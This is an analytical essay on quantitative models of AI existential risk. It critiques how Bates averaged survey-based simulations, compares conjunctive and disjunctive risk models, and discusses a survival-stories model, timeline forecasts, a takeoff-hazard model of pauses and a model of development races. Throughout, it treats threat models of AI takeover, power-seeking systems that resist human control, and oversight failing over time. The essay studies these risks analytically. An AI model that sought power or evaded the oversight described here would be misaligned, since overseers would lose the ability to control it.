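Bates put the risk at 1.6%, which is the geometric mean of the odds across 5,000 simulation runs, converted back into a probability. The simple mean of the same runs is about 9.6%. The choice of mean mattered because 1.6% is below the 3% threshold for the Future Fund's larger prize, while 9.6% isn't low enough even for the smaller one.

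### Which average answers the question?

Critics of the essay argued that a probability people can act on has to be the simple mean. The Future Fund had described its probabilities as fair betting odds, at which it would be roughly indifferent between the two sides of a bet.

Suppose a gambler wins only if two coins both land heads. One coin is fair. The other lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time, and the gambler has no idea which. The chance of winning is either 1% or 49%, which averages to 25%. If a win pays $80 and a loss costs $20, the gambler gains $5 per bet on average and should accept. Using the geometric mean of the odds instead gives a 9% chance of winning, which would imply an average loss of about $11 on the same bet.

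Bates's own runs support the critics. In 7.6% of them, the risk was above 35%. Even if the risk were exactly 35% in those runs and zero in the rest, the overall probability of catastrophe would be 2.7%, well above his headline figure.

The geometric mean is easier to justify when the numbers are several people's forecasts of one event. It reflects how much more confident a forecast of 99.99% is than one of 99%, and its defenders cite two large comparisons in which it beat both the simple mean and the median. But Bates treats each run as a possible world with its own level of risk, and probabilities across possible worlds are combined by simple averaging. Each run also usually mixes answers from several people, so it isn't any one person's forecast.

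In his replies, Bates said he only weakly preferred the geometric mean. His main point was that any single average hides the distribution that should guide what people do. He compared the problem to buying a house with a 10% chance of catching fire each year. A builder then tells the owner that houses in the area wired by one bad electrician have a 50% chance of fire, while the rest have about 1%. The owner should find out who did the wiring, then either sell quickly or stop worrying, because precautions suited to a 10% risk would be wrong in both cases.

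That is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't justify the 1.6%. Until the owner finds out, a fair insurance premium still reflects the 10%. The comparison also assumes there is a fact to discover, but the spread in Bates's simulation comes from differences of opinion. If catastrophe depended on something as unpredictable as a future coin toss, the respondents could still disagree about the odds, and no investigation today would reveal which kind of world this is.

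### More uncertainty lowers the median but not the mean

The 2023 MTAIR paper *A model-based approach to AI existential risk* placed a distribution around each of Carlsmith's six probabilities and steadily widened all six. With no spread, the model gave Carlsmith's 5%. As the spread grew, the median estimate fell to about 0.75%, while the mean stayed almost level.

The explanation is a rearrangement of the definition of covariance:

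E[xy] = E[x]E[y] + cov(x, y)

Here *x* and *y* are uncertain probabilities for two premises, and E is the average over many random draws. When *x* and *y* are drawn independently, their covariance is zero, so the average of the product equals the product of the averages, however wide the distributions are. The same holds for six premises.

MTAIR's mean fell slightly because the modellers held each distribution's median fixed as they widened it, which moved that distribution's mean a little. When they held the means fixed instead, the fall disappeared.

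The same rule holds for Bates's survey. Multiplying the respondents' simple average answers to the six questions gives 9.7%, almost exactly the 9.6% from the simulation. So estimating the mean risk under independence doesn't require the simulation.

Bates borrowed the method from Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, who used it for a different purpose, to work out how surprising it is that humans have seen no other civilisations. For that they needed the probability that the number of civilisations is below one. If there were a 50% chance of ten billion civilisations and a 50% chance of none, the average would be five billion, but seeing none would not be surprising. Adding uncertainty to their model does make it more likely that humans are alone in the galaxy.

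Each run of an AI risk model already produces a probability of catastrophe, and the overall probability is the average across runs. MTAIR therefore calls the apparent fall in risk an illusion. If the fall were real, people could reduce the risk by becoming less certain of their estimates.

This objection doesn't apply to Bates's claim that the risk is probably below 3%, because that claim is about the distribution. But the claim depends on the independence assumption.

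### Optimists and pessimists

Carlsmith's probabilities are conditional, so they can account for links between events. A forecaster who thinks misaligned systems will be harder to stop if alignment is hard can build that into the probability of disempowerment. Correlation between *estimates* is a separate problem, which arises when someone who has overestimated one premise's probability has probably overestimated the next one's too.

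One of Bates's critics illustrated this with an imaginary optimist and pessimist. The optimist gives each of the six premises 10%, for an overall probability of one in a million. The pessimist gives each premise 99%, for an overall probability of 94%. Mixing their answers at random, as Bates's simulation does, produces 64 equally likely combinations. Only one has 99% for every premise. Six have a single 10% answer and come to about 9.5% each, and the other 57 are below 1%.

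| Two imaginary people | Each person's answers kept together | Answers mixed at random |
|---|---|---|
| Simple mean | 47% | 2.6% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.4% | 0.1% |

The covariance formula accounts for the gap in the first row. The first two premises each average 54.5%, and the product of those averages is 29.7%. Adding the covariance of 19.8 percentage points gives 49.5%, which is also the average of the two people's own products, 1% and 98%. The same effect is larger over six premises, where the product of the averages is 2.6% and the average of the products is 47%.

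Averaging the two totals assumes that either the optimist or the pessimist is right about all the premises. Mixing their answers assumes that each is right about some premises, chosen at random. Neither assumption is very plausible. If the pessimist turned out to be wrong about the first premise, it would be reasonable to trust the pessimist's other five answers less, but not to ignore them.

The right treatment also depends on why the answers are correlated. If the pessimist is gloomy by temperament, mixing removes an error shared by all their answers. But if the pessimist has one underlying belief that bears on every premise, such as that advanced AI will behave like an agent with its own goals, mixing produces combinations that nobody believes. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives some reason to think that underlying beliefs matter. It describes experts as divided between those who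 see AI as a controllable tool with a low risk of catastrophe and those who see it as an uncontrollable agent with a high one.

Bates acknowledges that the method breaks down if inputs are strongly correlated. For example, the first artificial general intelligence might be an emulation of a human brain, which could make alignment easy because the system would start with human values. When a commenter suggested comparing the mixed answers with each respondent's own total, Bates did so.

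| Bates's survey | Each respondent's answers kept together | Answers mixed at random |
|---|---|---|
| Simple mean | 17.3% | 9.6% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 2.3% | 1.6% |

Some respondents skipped questions, so the columns would differ slightly even without correlation. Still, mixing the answers cuts the simple mean by more than 40%. Bates didn't think an error of that size mattered much when the estimates were already uncertain by a factor of ten.

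Keeping the answers together matters when comparing drivers, because it multiplies the simple mean by 1.8. That is about the same effect as assuming containment is certain to fail, which would multiply Bates's total by 1.75. The choice of average matters far more than either. Switching from the geometric mean of odds to the simple mean multiplies the estimate by about 6 if the answers are mixed and by 7.5 if they are kept together.

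The geometric mean also makes correlation hard to notice, because the log of a product is a sum, and the average of a sum doesn't depend on whether its terms are correlated. With a complete set of answers, the geometric mean of the *probabilities* would therefore be identical in both columns. The geometric mean of the *odds* changes only because odds grow much faster than probabilities when the risk is high.

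Bates also checked whether answers to different questions were correlated. He found more correlations than chance would produce, mostly involving the question on alignment, but thought the independence assumption was still reasonable. A critic replied that he should have compared the logarithms of the answers, because the model multiplies them. On a log scale, the answers of Carlsmith's reviewers were strongly correlated, though much of the correlation came from one reviewer with very low estimates.

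Correlation could also change the ranking of premises. In the earlier three-question example, one respondent's answers multiply to 2.4% and the other's to 65%. If their answers are mixed, knowing the incentives answer doesn't help tell a low-risk run from a high-risk one. If each person's answers stay together, there are only two possible worlds, and the answer to any one question is enough to tell them apart. This is true even for incentives, where the answers are close (95% and 90%) and the lower one belongs to the high-risk world. The incentives answer identifies the respondent, but it doesn't show that incentives matter.

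The effect would be weaker with 42 respondents, but it could still make some premises look more informative than they are. Bates reported new totals with each respondent's answers kept together, but not a new ranking, so his case for containment depends on the runs that mixed answers from different respondents.

### Four steps instead of six

Bates also merged some of the model's steps to make a shorter, four-step version. He reasoned that permanent disempowerment and a bad outcome for humanity might be so closely linked that the simulation shouldn't draw them separately, and that using an AGI for any real task might automatically give it a route to high-impact resources.

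The share of very low-risk runs seemed to fall somewhat, and the geometric mean of odds hardly changed. Bates explained the fall by saying that six low draws in a row were no longer possible, which ruled out risks as small as one in a million. But a single low draw among the remaining four still makes a run low-risk. Merged steps are also more likely to have low values, because a respondent's low answer to either half now makes their answer for the whole low.

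The stability of the headline geometric mean is weak evidence that the result is robust. Merging two steps means multiplying each respondent's two answers before the simulation draws from them. This leaves the average logarithm of the product unchanged, so the geometric mean would have barely moved even if the paired answers were strongly correlated. The simple mean would have changed with that correlation, but he didn't report it for the four-step version.

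Low-risk runs also outnumbered high-risk ones when Bates ran the same simulation on the answers of Carlsmith and his reviewers. To test whether the method itself creates this skew, he varied Carlsmith's own numbers by at most 1%, and the results stayed close to Carlsmith's original estimate. The skew therefore comes from multiplying inputs that vary widely, and it should appear in any survey whose respondents disagree by factors of ten. But all of these tests assume that catastrophe requires every step to happen.

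### When every safeguard has to hold

In a conjunctive model, catastrophe requires every condition, so its probability can't be higher than that of any one condition. In a disjunctive model, any one condition is enough, so the probability of catastrophe can't be lower than that of any one condition. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* gives Carlsmith's argument as an example of the first and Soares's writing as an example of the second. It adds that both are simplifications, since a disaster could follow from two conditions together or from a third alone. If those three conditions were independent, with probabilities of 30%, 30% and 10%, the risk would be 18%.

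Suppose humanity survives only if six safeguards all hold, and each has a 90% chance of holding if the earlier ones have. The chance that all six hold is 0.9⁶, or 53%. That leaves a 47% chance of catastrophe, even though each safeguard looks reliable.

A disjunctive model differs from Carlsmith's in claiming that no single piece of good luck is enough to prevent catastrophe. Rewording his premises as negatives doesn't produce such a model, because "APS systems won't be feasible by 2070" would, if true, still prevent catastrophe by itself.

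Added uncertainty moves the median in opposite directions in the two models. The table uses two conditions or safeguards, each with a probability that is equally likely to be 10% or 90%.

| Model | Risk using the 50% averages | Mean risk with the spread | Median risk with the spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe needs both conditions | 25% | 25% | 9% |
| Survival needs both safeguards | 75% | 75% | 91% |

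One low draw can make a product small. In the conjunctive model, the product is the probability of catastrophe, so a typical run gives a lower risk than the mean. In the disjunctive model, the product is the probability of survival, so a typical run gives a higher risk than the mean. The mean itself stays the same in both models.

Ignoring correlation understates the mean risk in a conjunctive model but overstates it in a disjunctive one. Suppose the optimist and pessimist from the earlier example had instead estimated the chance that each of six necessary safeguards will hold, so that the person who answered 99% is now the optimist. If each person's answers are kept together, the average chance of survival is 47% and the risk is 53%. If the answers are mixed between the two people, survival drops to 2.6% and the risk rises to 97%.

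The structure also affects which inputs matter. In Carlsmith's conjunctive model, one completely reliable barrier removes the risk. In a disjunctive model with six safeguards that must all hold, each 90% reliable, making one perfect lowers the risk only from 47% to 41%, and losing one makes catastrophe certain. If five safeguards are 99% reliable and the sixth is 60% reliable, the risk is 43%. Making the sixth perfect would cut the risk to 5%, but making any of the others perfect would cut it by less than a percentage point. A premise that ranks first in a conjunctive model may therefore not rank first in a disjunctive one, even if its estimated probability stays the same.

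### Does humanity survive by default?

Soares argues that AI is a case where survival needs many things to go right. Many groups are trying to build AGI, and any one of them might cause an existential catastrophe. To prevent that, someone would have to build an aligned system and quickly use it to end the danger from everyone else. According to *A model-based approach to AI existential risk*, this view rests partly on his beliefs that alignment is extremely difficult, that AI capabilities will grow fast and that countermeasures probably won't work. Someone who rejects those beliefs has less reason to accept a model in which survival needs many things to go right.

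The number of groups can matter a lot. If each of ten developers has an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is about 40%. If they all rely on the same alignment method, which works for everyone or fails for everyone, the total risk is 5%. So the argument is strongest if developers differ in how careful they are, or if the method can fail for one developer and not another. Bates lists a related weakness in his own model, which assumes that people only ever invent one AGI, even though containing the first system doesn't guarantee that they will contain the next.

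Lifland objects to how people think about the premises. Players of strategy board games often aim for "win conditions", positions from which they would be confident of winning. He suggests thinking about AI the same way and asking how likely humanity is to reach a stable state in which nobody will deploy a system that disempowers people. In an intermediate win condition, the leading developers might agree to slow down while weaker aligned systems police everyone else and researchers work on alignment.

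Carlsmith's premises, he argues, encourage readers to picture one system or group of systems taking over. Readers then underestimate, he says, how many actors would all have to be restrained, and feel overconfident giving any premise a very high probability.

Carlsmith agreed that it matters whether the world reaches a state in which nobody deploys such systems. But he thought estimating the chance of a near-ideal future would bring in too much else, including deliberate misuse, disappointing outcomes without any obvious disaster, and risks unrelated to AI. Lifland replied that a state can be stable enough to avoid catastrophe without being ideal. This narrower version of Lifland's proposal avoids Carlsmith's objection, but it needs a definition of "stable enough" and an estimate of the chance of reaching such a state by any available route.

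Critics of disjunctive models say that they leave out the possibility that people avoid disaster by responding to problems as they appear, without ever completing the list of safeguards. *A model-based approach to AI existential risk* notes that humanity survived earlier threats without first securing complete safety, and that many experts find an unplanned success credible. The safeguards these models treat as necessary may only be useful. In the six-safeguard example, if people had a 50% chance of recovering whenever a safeguard failed, the risk would fall from 47% to 26%.

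A conjunctive model can have the same bias in reverse, because a long chain of steps may leave out other routes to catastrophe. MTAIR's modellers concluded that people should be uncertain about a model's structure as well as its inputs. They suggested comparing Carlsmith's model with a disjunctive one, but had built only Carlsmith's.

Even a small weight on the disjunctive model can account for much of the combined estimate. If someone gives 90% weight to Carlsmith's 5% and 10% to the illustrative 47%, the combined estimate is about 9%, and about half of that comes from the disjunctive model. With equal weights, the estimate is 26%. For comparison, certainty that alignment is difficult would raise Carlsmith's estimate only to 12.8%.

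### Four ways to survive

The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026) have since built a model that starts from survival. In *AI Survival Stories*, they identify four main ways humanity could live through the development of AI over the next few thousand years.

| Survival story | How humanity survives | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful | AI systems may help to improve AI, and large numbers of human-level systems could be dangerous even without superintelligence |
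| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans the research | Everyone has to agree, although each country or company gains by continuing |
| Alignment | Powerful systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity | Systems may compete with people for resources and resist human control |
| Oversight | People reliably detect and disable dangerous systems | Protection has to be almost perfect for a very long time |

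Cappelen and colleagues treat the four survival stories as layers of protection, each of which matters only if the earlier ones have failed. The probability of destruction is the product of four failure probabilities, each conditional on the earlier failures. If every layer has a 50% chance of working, the risk is 6.25%. At 10% each, it is 66%, and at 90% each, it is one in ten thousand. They conclude that fairly conservative estimates still imply a risk of at least about 5%, and that anyone who wants to rule out a significant risk needs great confidence in the survival stories.

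*AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025), a commentary on the paper, describes this as reversing the usual debate, which assumes that humanity will survive and then asks how a catastrophe could happen. The reversal puts the burden of argument on optimists, but the arithmetic is still conjunctive because catastrophe requires all four layers to fail. One success is therefore enough to prevent it, as in Carlsmith's model but not in Soares's picture.

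If each layer has a 50% chance of failing, all four have a maximum multiplier of two, so the calculation gives no reason to rank one above another. Any ranking would have to come from the arguments about each story.

Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, argues that a 50% chance of success for each layer is too optimistic for someone with no further information. Some oversight methods would use AI to watch other AI, which works only if the watching AI is aligned. If half of the possible methods depend on alignment in this way, they fail when alignment fails. Oversight then has a 25% chance of working instead of 50%, and the risk rises from 6.25% to 9.4%. That is a 50% increase, although the commentary puts it at roughly 33%. If a third of the methods depend on alignment and another third on a research ban, the risk rises to 10.4%.

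Cappelen and colleagues already specified that each probability should assume the earlier layers have failed, so the formula can accommodate this point. It would be a mistake to enter 50% four times without considering what the earlier failures imply.

The exact size of the increase is not very reliable because it depends on giving equal probability to each category of oversight, a principle Grossi acknowledges is controversial. Dividing the methods into different categories would give a different figure.

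Unknown survival stories, by contrast, lower the estimate. Adding a fifth layer for possibilities nobody has thought of, with a 50% chance of working, halves the risk from 6.25% to 3.1%. If that layer contained four separate stories, each with a 50% chance of working, the risk would fall to 0.4%. Nobody can know how many such stories there are, so Grossi argues that forecasters can't give a sensible numerical range for the overall risk without first specifying a probability for the unknown ones.

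Attempts to strengthen one layer can also weaken another. Cappelen and colleagues imagine that in 2030 a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city. Because there is no disaster, nobody bans further research, and ten years later a stronger system defeats the same technology and destroys humanity. Grossi describes the opposite danger, in which an accident leads to a research ban, funding disappears, and a powerful system emerges anyway, when people have only outdated methods for controlling it. The four-layer calculation can represent either story if a forecaster adjusts the later probabilities, but it doesn't determine how large the adjustments should be.

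The oversight layer must succeed every year, so a conjunctive model can contain a step that is disjunctive over time, where failure in any one year is enough. If dangerous systems exist and oversight has an independent 0.1% chance of failing disastrously each year, the chance of at least one failure over 1,000 years is 63%. Keeping that chance below 10% would require an annual risk below about one in 9,500.

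Cappelen and colleagues make a version of this argument, saying that small risks accumulate unless they are perfectly correlated. They expect periods in which new capabilities outpace the methods for controlling them, and enough such periods could make destruction likely even if oversight works most of the time. In a later response to critics, they again appeal to the long horizon to defend their doubts about alignment. The argument is weaker if most of the danger comes during a short transition, after which the annual risk falls close to zero.

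The long horizon also limits comparisons between the 6.25% and Carlsmith's 5%, which is an estimate of the risk by 2070. The two models count different outcomes as well. The survival stories paper counts extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, and a loss of human autonomy. It doesn't count a world in which AI systems hold political power but people remain largely free in their personal lives, though such a loss of control would satisfy Carlsmith's fifth premise if it were permanent.

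## How much do timelines matter once alignment research takes time?

Carlsmith's timelines premise is that APS systems become feasible by 2070. Arrival in 2030 and arrival in 2065 both satisfy it, and his other five probabilities are the same for both. But arrival in 2065 would give researchers 35 more years to work on alignment, so the date should change the later premises too. The maximum multiplier of 1.54 for timelines does not include that effect.

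An example with invented numbers shows how large this effect could be. Suppose Carlsmith's 65% is split equally between arrival before 2045 and arrival from 2045 to 2070, and the alignment-difficulty premise has a 60% probability if the systems arrive early and 20% if they arrive late. The average is still 40% and the total is still 5.1%, so the six-step product is correct as an average. But someone who learned when the systems would arrive should raise the total to 11.9% if the arrival was early and lower it to 4.0% if it was late. A model that keeps alignment difficulty at 40% gives 7.9% in both cases. In this example, learning that the systems will arrive early multiplies the estimate by 2.3, almost as much as becoming certain that the alignment-difficulty premise is true (2.5).

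### A race between three outcomes

Bates modeled this effect in a second essay, which he entered in Open Philanthropy's worldviews contest. He compared Carlsmith's argument to a hurdles race with one runner, where the only question is whether the runner finishes. Bates wanted to know whether an out-of-control AI would finish first.

Bates's model has three competing outcomes. The first is an out-of-control AI, which has to pass Carlsmith's steps. The second is an unrelated catastrophe, which covers pandemics, asteroid impacts, permanent totalitarian rule and the deliberate use of AI to cause mass death. The third is a solution to alignment, which he defines as eliminating the risk from out-of-control AI.

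Each run of the simulation works roughly as follows:

- The program picks a date for the invention of AI from the answers to Bates's 2022 survey. He capped the dates so that invention always happens before 2070.
- It decides whether each later step towards an AI catastrophe happens, using the survey's average probability for that step, and adds a delay between steps.
- It picks a date for the alignment solution. If a respondent left that date blank, Bates assumed they thought alignment was impossible.
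- It checks whether and when an unrelated catastrophe occurs, using published estimates for the risks that don't involve AI.
- The earliest outcome wins.

Alignment appears twice in this model. It may be so easy that nobody needs to do special work. This possibility is one of the steps on the AI's own track and doesn't depend on the date. Alignment may also be hard but solvable, in which case whether the solution comes in time depends on the date.

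Multiplying the survey's step probabilities together, without the race, gave a 9.8% risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI. Adding the race lowered the risk to 6.7%. Bates mistakenly calls this an increase of about 30%, but his own figures show a fall of about a third. He fixed the step probabilities at their averages so that any change would come from the model's structure. The 9.8% is therefore comparable to the simple mean in his first essay, not to that essay's headline estimate of 1.6%.

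The fall also overstates how much safer humanity is in the model. As Bates points out, much of the lost probability went to other disasters, such as nuclear war or totalitarian rule. If one of these destroys the world first, the outcome no longer counts as an AI catastrophe.

He then fixed the date of invention and found that moving it from 2024 to 2070 roughly halved the risk from out-of-control AI. He estimated that each year of delay adds about 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a good AI future, though he wasn't confident that the model could support such a precise figure. Both runs assume that AI arrives before the deadline, so Carlsmith's product would be the same for both.

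### Why alignment sometimes wins

The survey's median date for an AI catastrophe was between 2054 and 2057, depending on how Bates asked the question, and the median date for solving alignment was 2060. A model that used only these medians would always put the solution to alignment three to six years after the catastrophe.

Individual answers varied far more than that. About 20% of respondents put alignment strictly before catastrophe, and a few more put the two at almost the same date. Among those who thought alignment possible within a century, 65% expected it to come first. Only one person expected alignment before the invention of AI, so everyone else who expected it before catastrophe placed it between the two.

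If the program kept each respondent's dates together and used the same AI risk for everyone, alignment would prevent about a fifth of the catastrophes and leave the risk near 7.8%. Unrelated disasters can account for some of the remaining fall to 6.7%. Some may also come from the sampling, which appears to mix different people's dates, as in his first essay. Suppose one respondent expects catastrophe in 2040 and alignment in 2045, and another expects them in 2080 and 2085. Both think alignment will come too late. If the program mixes their dates, one of the four pairs has catastrophe in 2080 and alignment in 2045, so alignment comes first in a quarter of the samples even though neither person expected it to.

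Bates admits several limits:

- Alignment arrives in a single step, although it may come through many partial successes. He tried to include some of these, wasn't satisfied with the result and switched them off.
- Time may not be what holds alignment research back. If money or expertise does, a delay alone would help less.
- Governments might change their funding for alignment research as the danger became clearer, and the model has no way to represent that.
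- The 2022 survey's weaknesses, including its ambiguous questions and lack of a 2070 deadline, carry over.

In an exploratory version of his model, Bates let humanity win the race by developing a reliable test for whether a system is aligned before giving any system high-risk inputs. This moved a significant share of the probability from AI catastrophe to alignment. He guessed that a plausible multi-step account of alignment could halve the risk again.

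### Putting 2026 forecasts into the model

Bates's respondents gave their dates in October 2022, and many forecasters have since moved theirs earlier. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Lifland and Kokotajlo, regularly updates its forecasts. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company has an Automated Coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

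By November the group was focusing on a later milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, the point at which a company would do better with only automated researchers than with the best human team and no AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that this will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They changed their minds because METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the speedup.

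Other timelines are nearly as short. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gives a somewhat less than 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Inc. Russia reports that Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, raised his probability of artificial general intelligence by 2028 from 50% to 65%.

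The main slow forecast comes from an expert panel that the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed in April and May 2026. According to Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, the panel's median date for artificial general intelligence was 2050. The panel defined this as AI that outperforms top-10% experts at 90% of non-physical work for no more than five times the human cost. That definition is demanding, so the choice of milestone explains some of the gap between 2027 and 2050. Lee also notes that the *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual industry review, predicts "AGI 2027" without defining the term, which makes the forecast hard to score and impossible to use as a model input.

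An early arrival date for AI would raise Bates's risk estimate. His run with invention in 2024, which approximates the decisive systems arriving in 2027, gave about twice the risk of his 2070 run. A date around 2050 would probably leave the estimate near his base case or slightly below it, because respondents whose median catastrophe was in the mid-2050s must mostly have expected AI before then. At his rate of 0.1 percentage points a year, moving the date from 2050 to 2027 adds a little over two points.

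The model also limits how far a fast date can raise the estimate, because the race can only remove catastrophes that would otherwise have happened. The risk can't rise above the 9.8% it would be without a race, about 1.5 times the base case. This explains why Bates found that time dependence matters less when catastrophe timelines are short. The competing outcomes then have little time to happen first, so on the fast forecasts his model nearly reduces to Carlsmith's. Carlsmith's factor of 1.54 would apply separately, since it concerns whether the systems arrive before 2070 at all. Together, the two factors would raise an estimate a little more than twofold.

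That limit holds only if an early arrival doesn't change the step probabilities. They might rise, for example because competition between developers leaves less room for caution. If AI systems speed up alignment research as well as AI development, the survey's median alignment date of 2060 is as out of date as its arrival dates, and updating only the arrival dates would bias the result towards catastrophe.

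Recent track records favour the faster timelines. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. This is a reason to discount superforecasters' timelines, but it is weaker evidence against their low estimates of permanent disempowerment, which 18 months of capability gains don't test.

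Ramez Naam argues for longer timelines in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He compares the length of tasks AI completes in benchmarks with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. He finds that real research tasks are messier and that AI manages much shorter ones. At an 80% success rate, the length of task AI could handle inside OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than the fast forecasts predicted. But the two sides are partly describing different companies, because Naam uses little data from Anthropic, which hasn't released comparable detail, while the November update relies on METR's estimate for Anthropic.

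### Where the fall from 75% to 40% comes from

In Bates's model, the arrival date is the input that matters. But the important period may begin only once AI can automate its own development, and risk may depend on how long this "takeoff" lasts. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models such a takeoff in a study of how long two rival countries could sustain a pause.

Gan's clock starts at the Automated Coder and stops when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. At each moment the world faces a hazard, the chance per month of a catastrophic failure or loss of control:

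hazard = [*h* + *k* × speed of progress] × e^(−*S*)

Here *h* is the danger of having a system of the current capability in use, and *k* is the danger of training a more capable one. Both depend on the capability level. *S* is the stock of safety knowledge, and the hazard halves each time *S* grows by about 0.69. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*), where *H* is the total hazard over the whole takeoff. An 18-month takeoff at full speed carries a 75% risk, which corresponds to an *H* of 1.386.

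Gan scales the hazard to make the full-speed risk 75%. He then models a 12-month pause in capability progress at the start, during which safety research continues at its usual level and computing power stays constant. He sets the productivity of safety research so that this pause lowers the risk to 40%. With that setting, the extra year multiplies every later hazard by 0.36, which cuts *H* from 1.386 to 0.493. Danger during the pause adds 0.018, and the total of 0.511 gives a risk of 40%. Gan chose both percentages by judgment, so the drop between them isn't evidence that a year of delay would have this effect.

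Gan took both figures from a worked example in *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 policy post by the AI Futures Project. The group says it is "highly uncertain about takeoff speed and alignment difficulty" and offers the numbers "for the sake of example". In the example, independent assessors estimate that a full-speed takeoff would last 1.5 years and carry a 75% chance of irreversible AI takeover. Under a safety-case regime, the government uses such assessments to cap each company's risk. The chance of takeover then falls to around 40% while the United States stays ahead of China.

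The AI Futures Project doesn't state how long the regulated takeoff in its example would last, but it divides the 40% risk among three companies at roughly 1% a month each. At that rate, the companies would reach 40% in about 17 months, slightly less than the 18 months of the full-speed takeoff. If a year's delay extended the takeoff to 30 months, each company could incur only about 0.6% a month. The AI Futures Project may have rounded the monthly figure, but the example doesn't establish that the lower risk comes from a longer takeoff.

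The post also credits the regime with benefits other than time, because companies would have reasons to use safer but costlier designs, monitor their systems more closely and withdraw a model they caught misbehaving. Gan attributes the whole improvement to a year of ordinary safety research, which he acknowledges is a modelling assumption. If some of it comes from these measures, a year of research alone would help less than the model implies.

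### The value of extra time depends on research productivity

Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the hazard, but Gan's pause equation can show how much the result depends on that number. The table holds the full-speed risk at 75% and changes only the productivity of safety research.

| Productivity of safety research | Risk after the 12-month pause |
|---|---|
| None | 76% |
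| Half of Gan's value | 57% |
| Gan's fitted value | 40% |
| Twice Gan's value | 17% |

If alignment research makes no progress during a 12-month pause, the pause slightly raises the risk, because existing systems stay in use for another year and nobody learns how to make their successors safer. The pause's effect ranges from a one-percentage-point increase in risk to a 58-point reduction, depending on how productive the research is, which forecasters can only guess.

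A companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), focuses on this question. It considers a regulator who promises both to cap the monthly hazard and to delay development by no more than a year. In its scenario, the final model's hazard would be about 57 times the cap without protection, so safety knowledge has to halve it almost six times. At the fitted productivity, this would take about 17 months even if the laboratory put all its computing power into safety research, and the whole takeoff can last at most 30 months. The regulator therefore cannot keep both promises if productivity is below 57% of the fitted value, however the laboratory divides its resources.

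It also matters when the extra time comes. AI Futures Project members warn that limiting research to a fixed share of computing power would add most of the time while systems are still relatively weak. They would rather slow down late, when the danger is greater and more capable AI could help with alignment. Gan's model also assumes that three quarters of the full-speed hazard falls in the second half of the capability scale, which a full-speed takeoff crosses in about three months.

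An extra year reduces risk much more in Gan's model than in Bates's. Bates spreads the chance of solving alignment over many decades, so one more year seldom changes whether alignment is solved before dangerous AI arrives. Gan adds the year just before the most dangerous systems appear and sets researchers' productivity at a level chosen to make that year valuable. He also ignores the calendar date, so an Automated Coder would carry the same 75% risk in 2027 as in 2040, however much researchers had learned in between. His check with a slower, 36-month takeoff keeps the 75% too, so it can't show whether a naturally slower takeoff would be safer.

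*Agreements Have a Clock* is mainly about a separate problem, how to get the extra time. Computing power keeps growing during a pause, so the longer the pause has lasted, the faster a country that secretly broke the agreement could catch up. In Gan's example, a follower that broke the agreement at the start of the pause would need 12 months to catch the leader. After one year it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7. As this warning time shrinks, monitoring has to become more intensive, and 18.9 months into the pause it costs more than the countries gain from cooperating. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to 31.8 months. Both durations depend on payoffs and costs that Gan chose for illustration.

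The benefit of a longer pause also depends on what happens when it ends. In Gan's model, a 24-month mutual pause leaves a 7% risk of catastrophe if the first country to complete the takeoff also ends the danger from the other's systems, and a 79% risk if the other country's takeoff continues and stays dangerous.

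## How much do deployment incentives and correctability matter when actors respond to one another?

Forecasters who use a premise list estimate one premise at a time, but developers, investors, governments and AI systems react to each other. A company that sees a rival close to releasing a powerful system may build its own sooner, test it less and connect it to more customers before anyone has worked out how to monitor it. Carlsmith's probabilities are conditional, so a forecaster can average over these reactions. But the list doesn't show how much the overall probability changes when one cause affects several premises at once.

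Suppose stiffer competition raises the probability of strong deployment incentives from Carlsmith's 80% to an invented 90%. This alone lifts his total from 5.1% to 5.8%. If the same competition also raises the probability of high-impact power-seeking from 65% to 75% and of permanent disempowerment from 40% to 50%, the total rises to 8.3%, or 1.6 times the original. Raising the incentives premise alone, even to 100%, would multiply the total by only 1.25, so competition can affect the estimate more than that premise can by itself.

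### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first AI, which it assumes will be very powerful. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and *µ*, then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Nobody gets a chance to correct a faulty AI, so the single probability 1 − *s* covers several of Carlsmith's later premises.

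Besides the number of teams, *n*, the race depends on:

- Enmity, *e*, or how much a team minds losing. At 0, teams don't care who builds a successful AI. At 1, a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.
- The weight of skill against risk-taking, *µ*. Cutting every precaution adds at most 1 to a team's score, so skill decides the race when *µ* is large and recklessness decides it when *µ* is close to 0.
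- Information. Teams may know nobody's capability (including their own), only their own, or everyone's.

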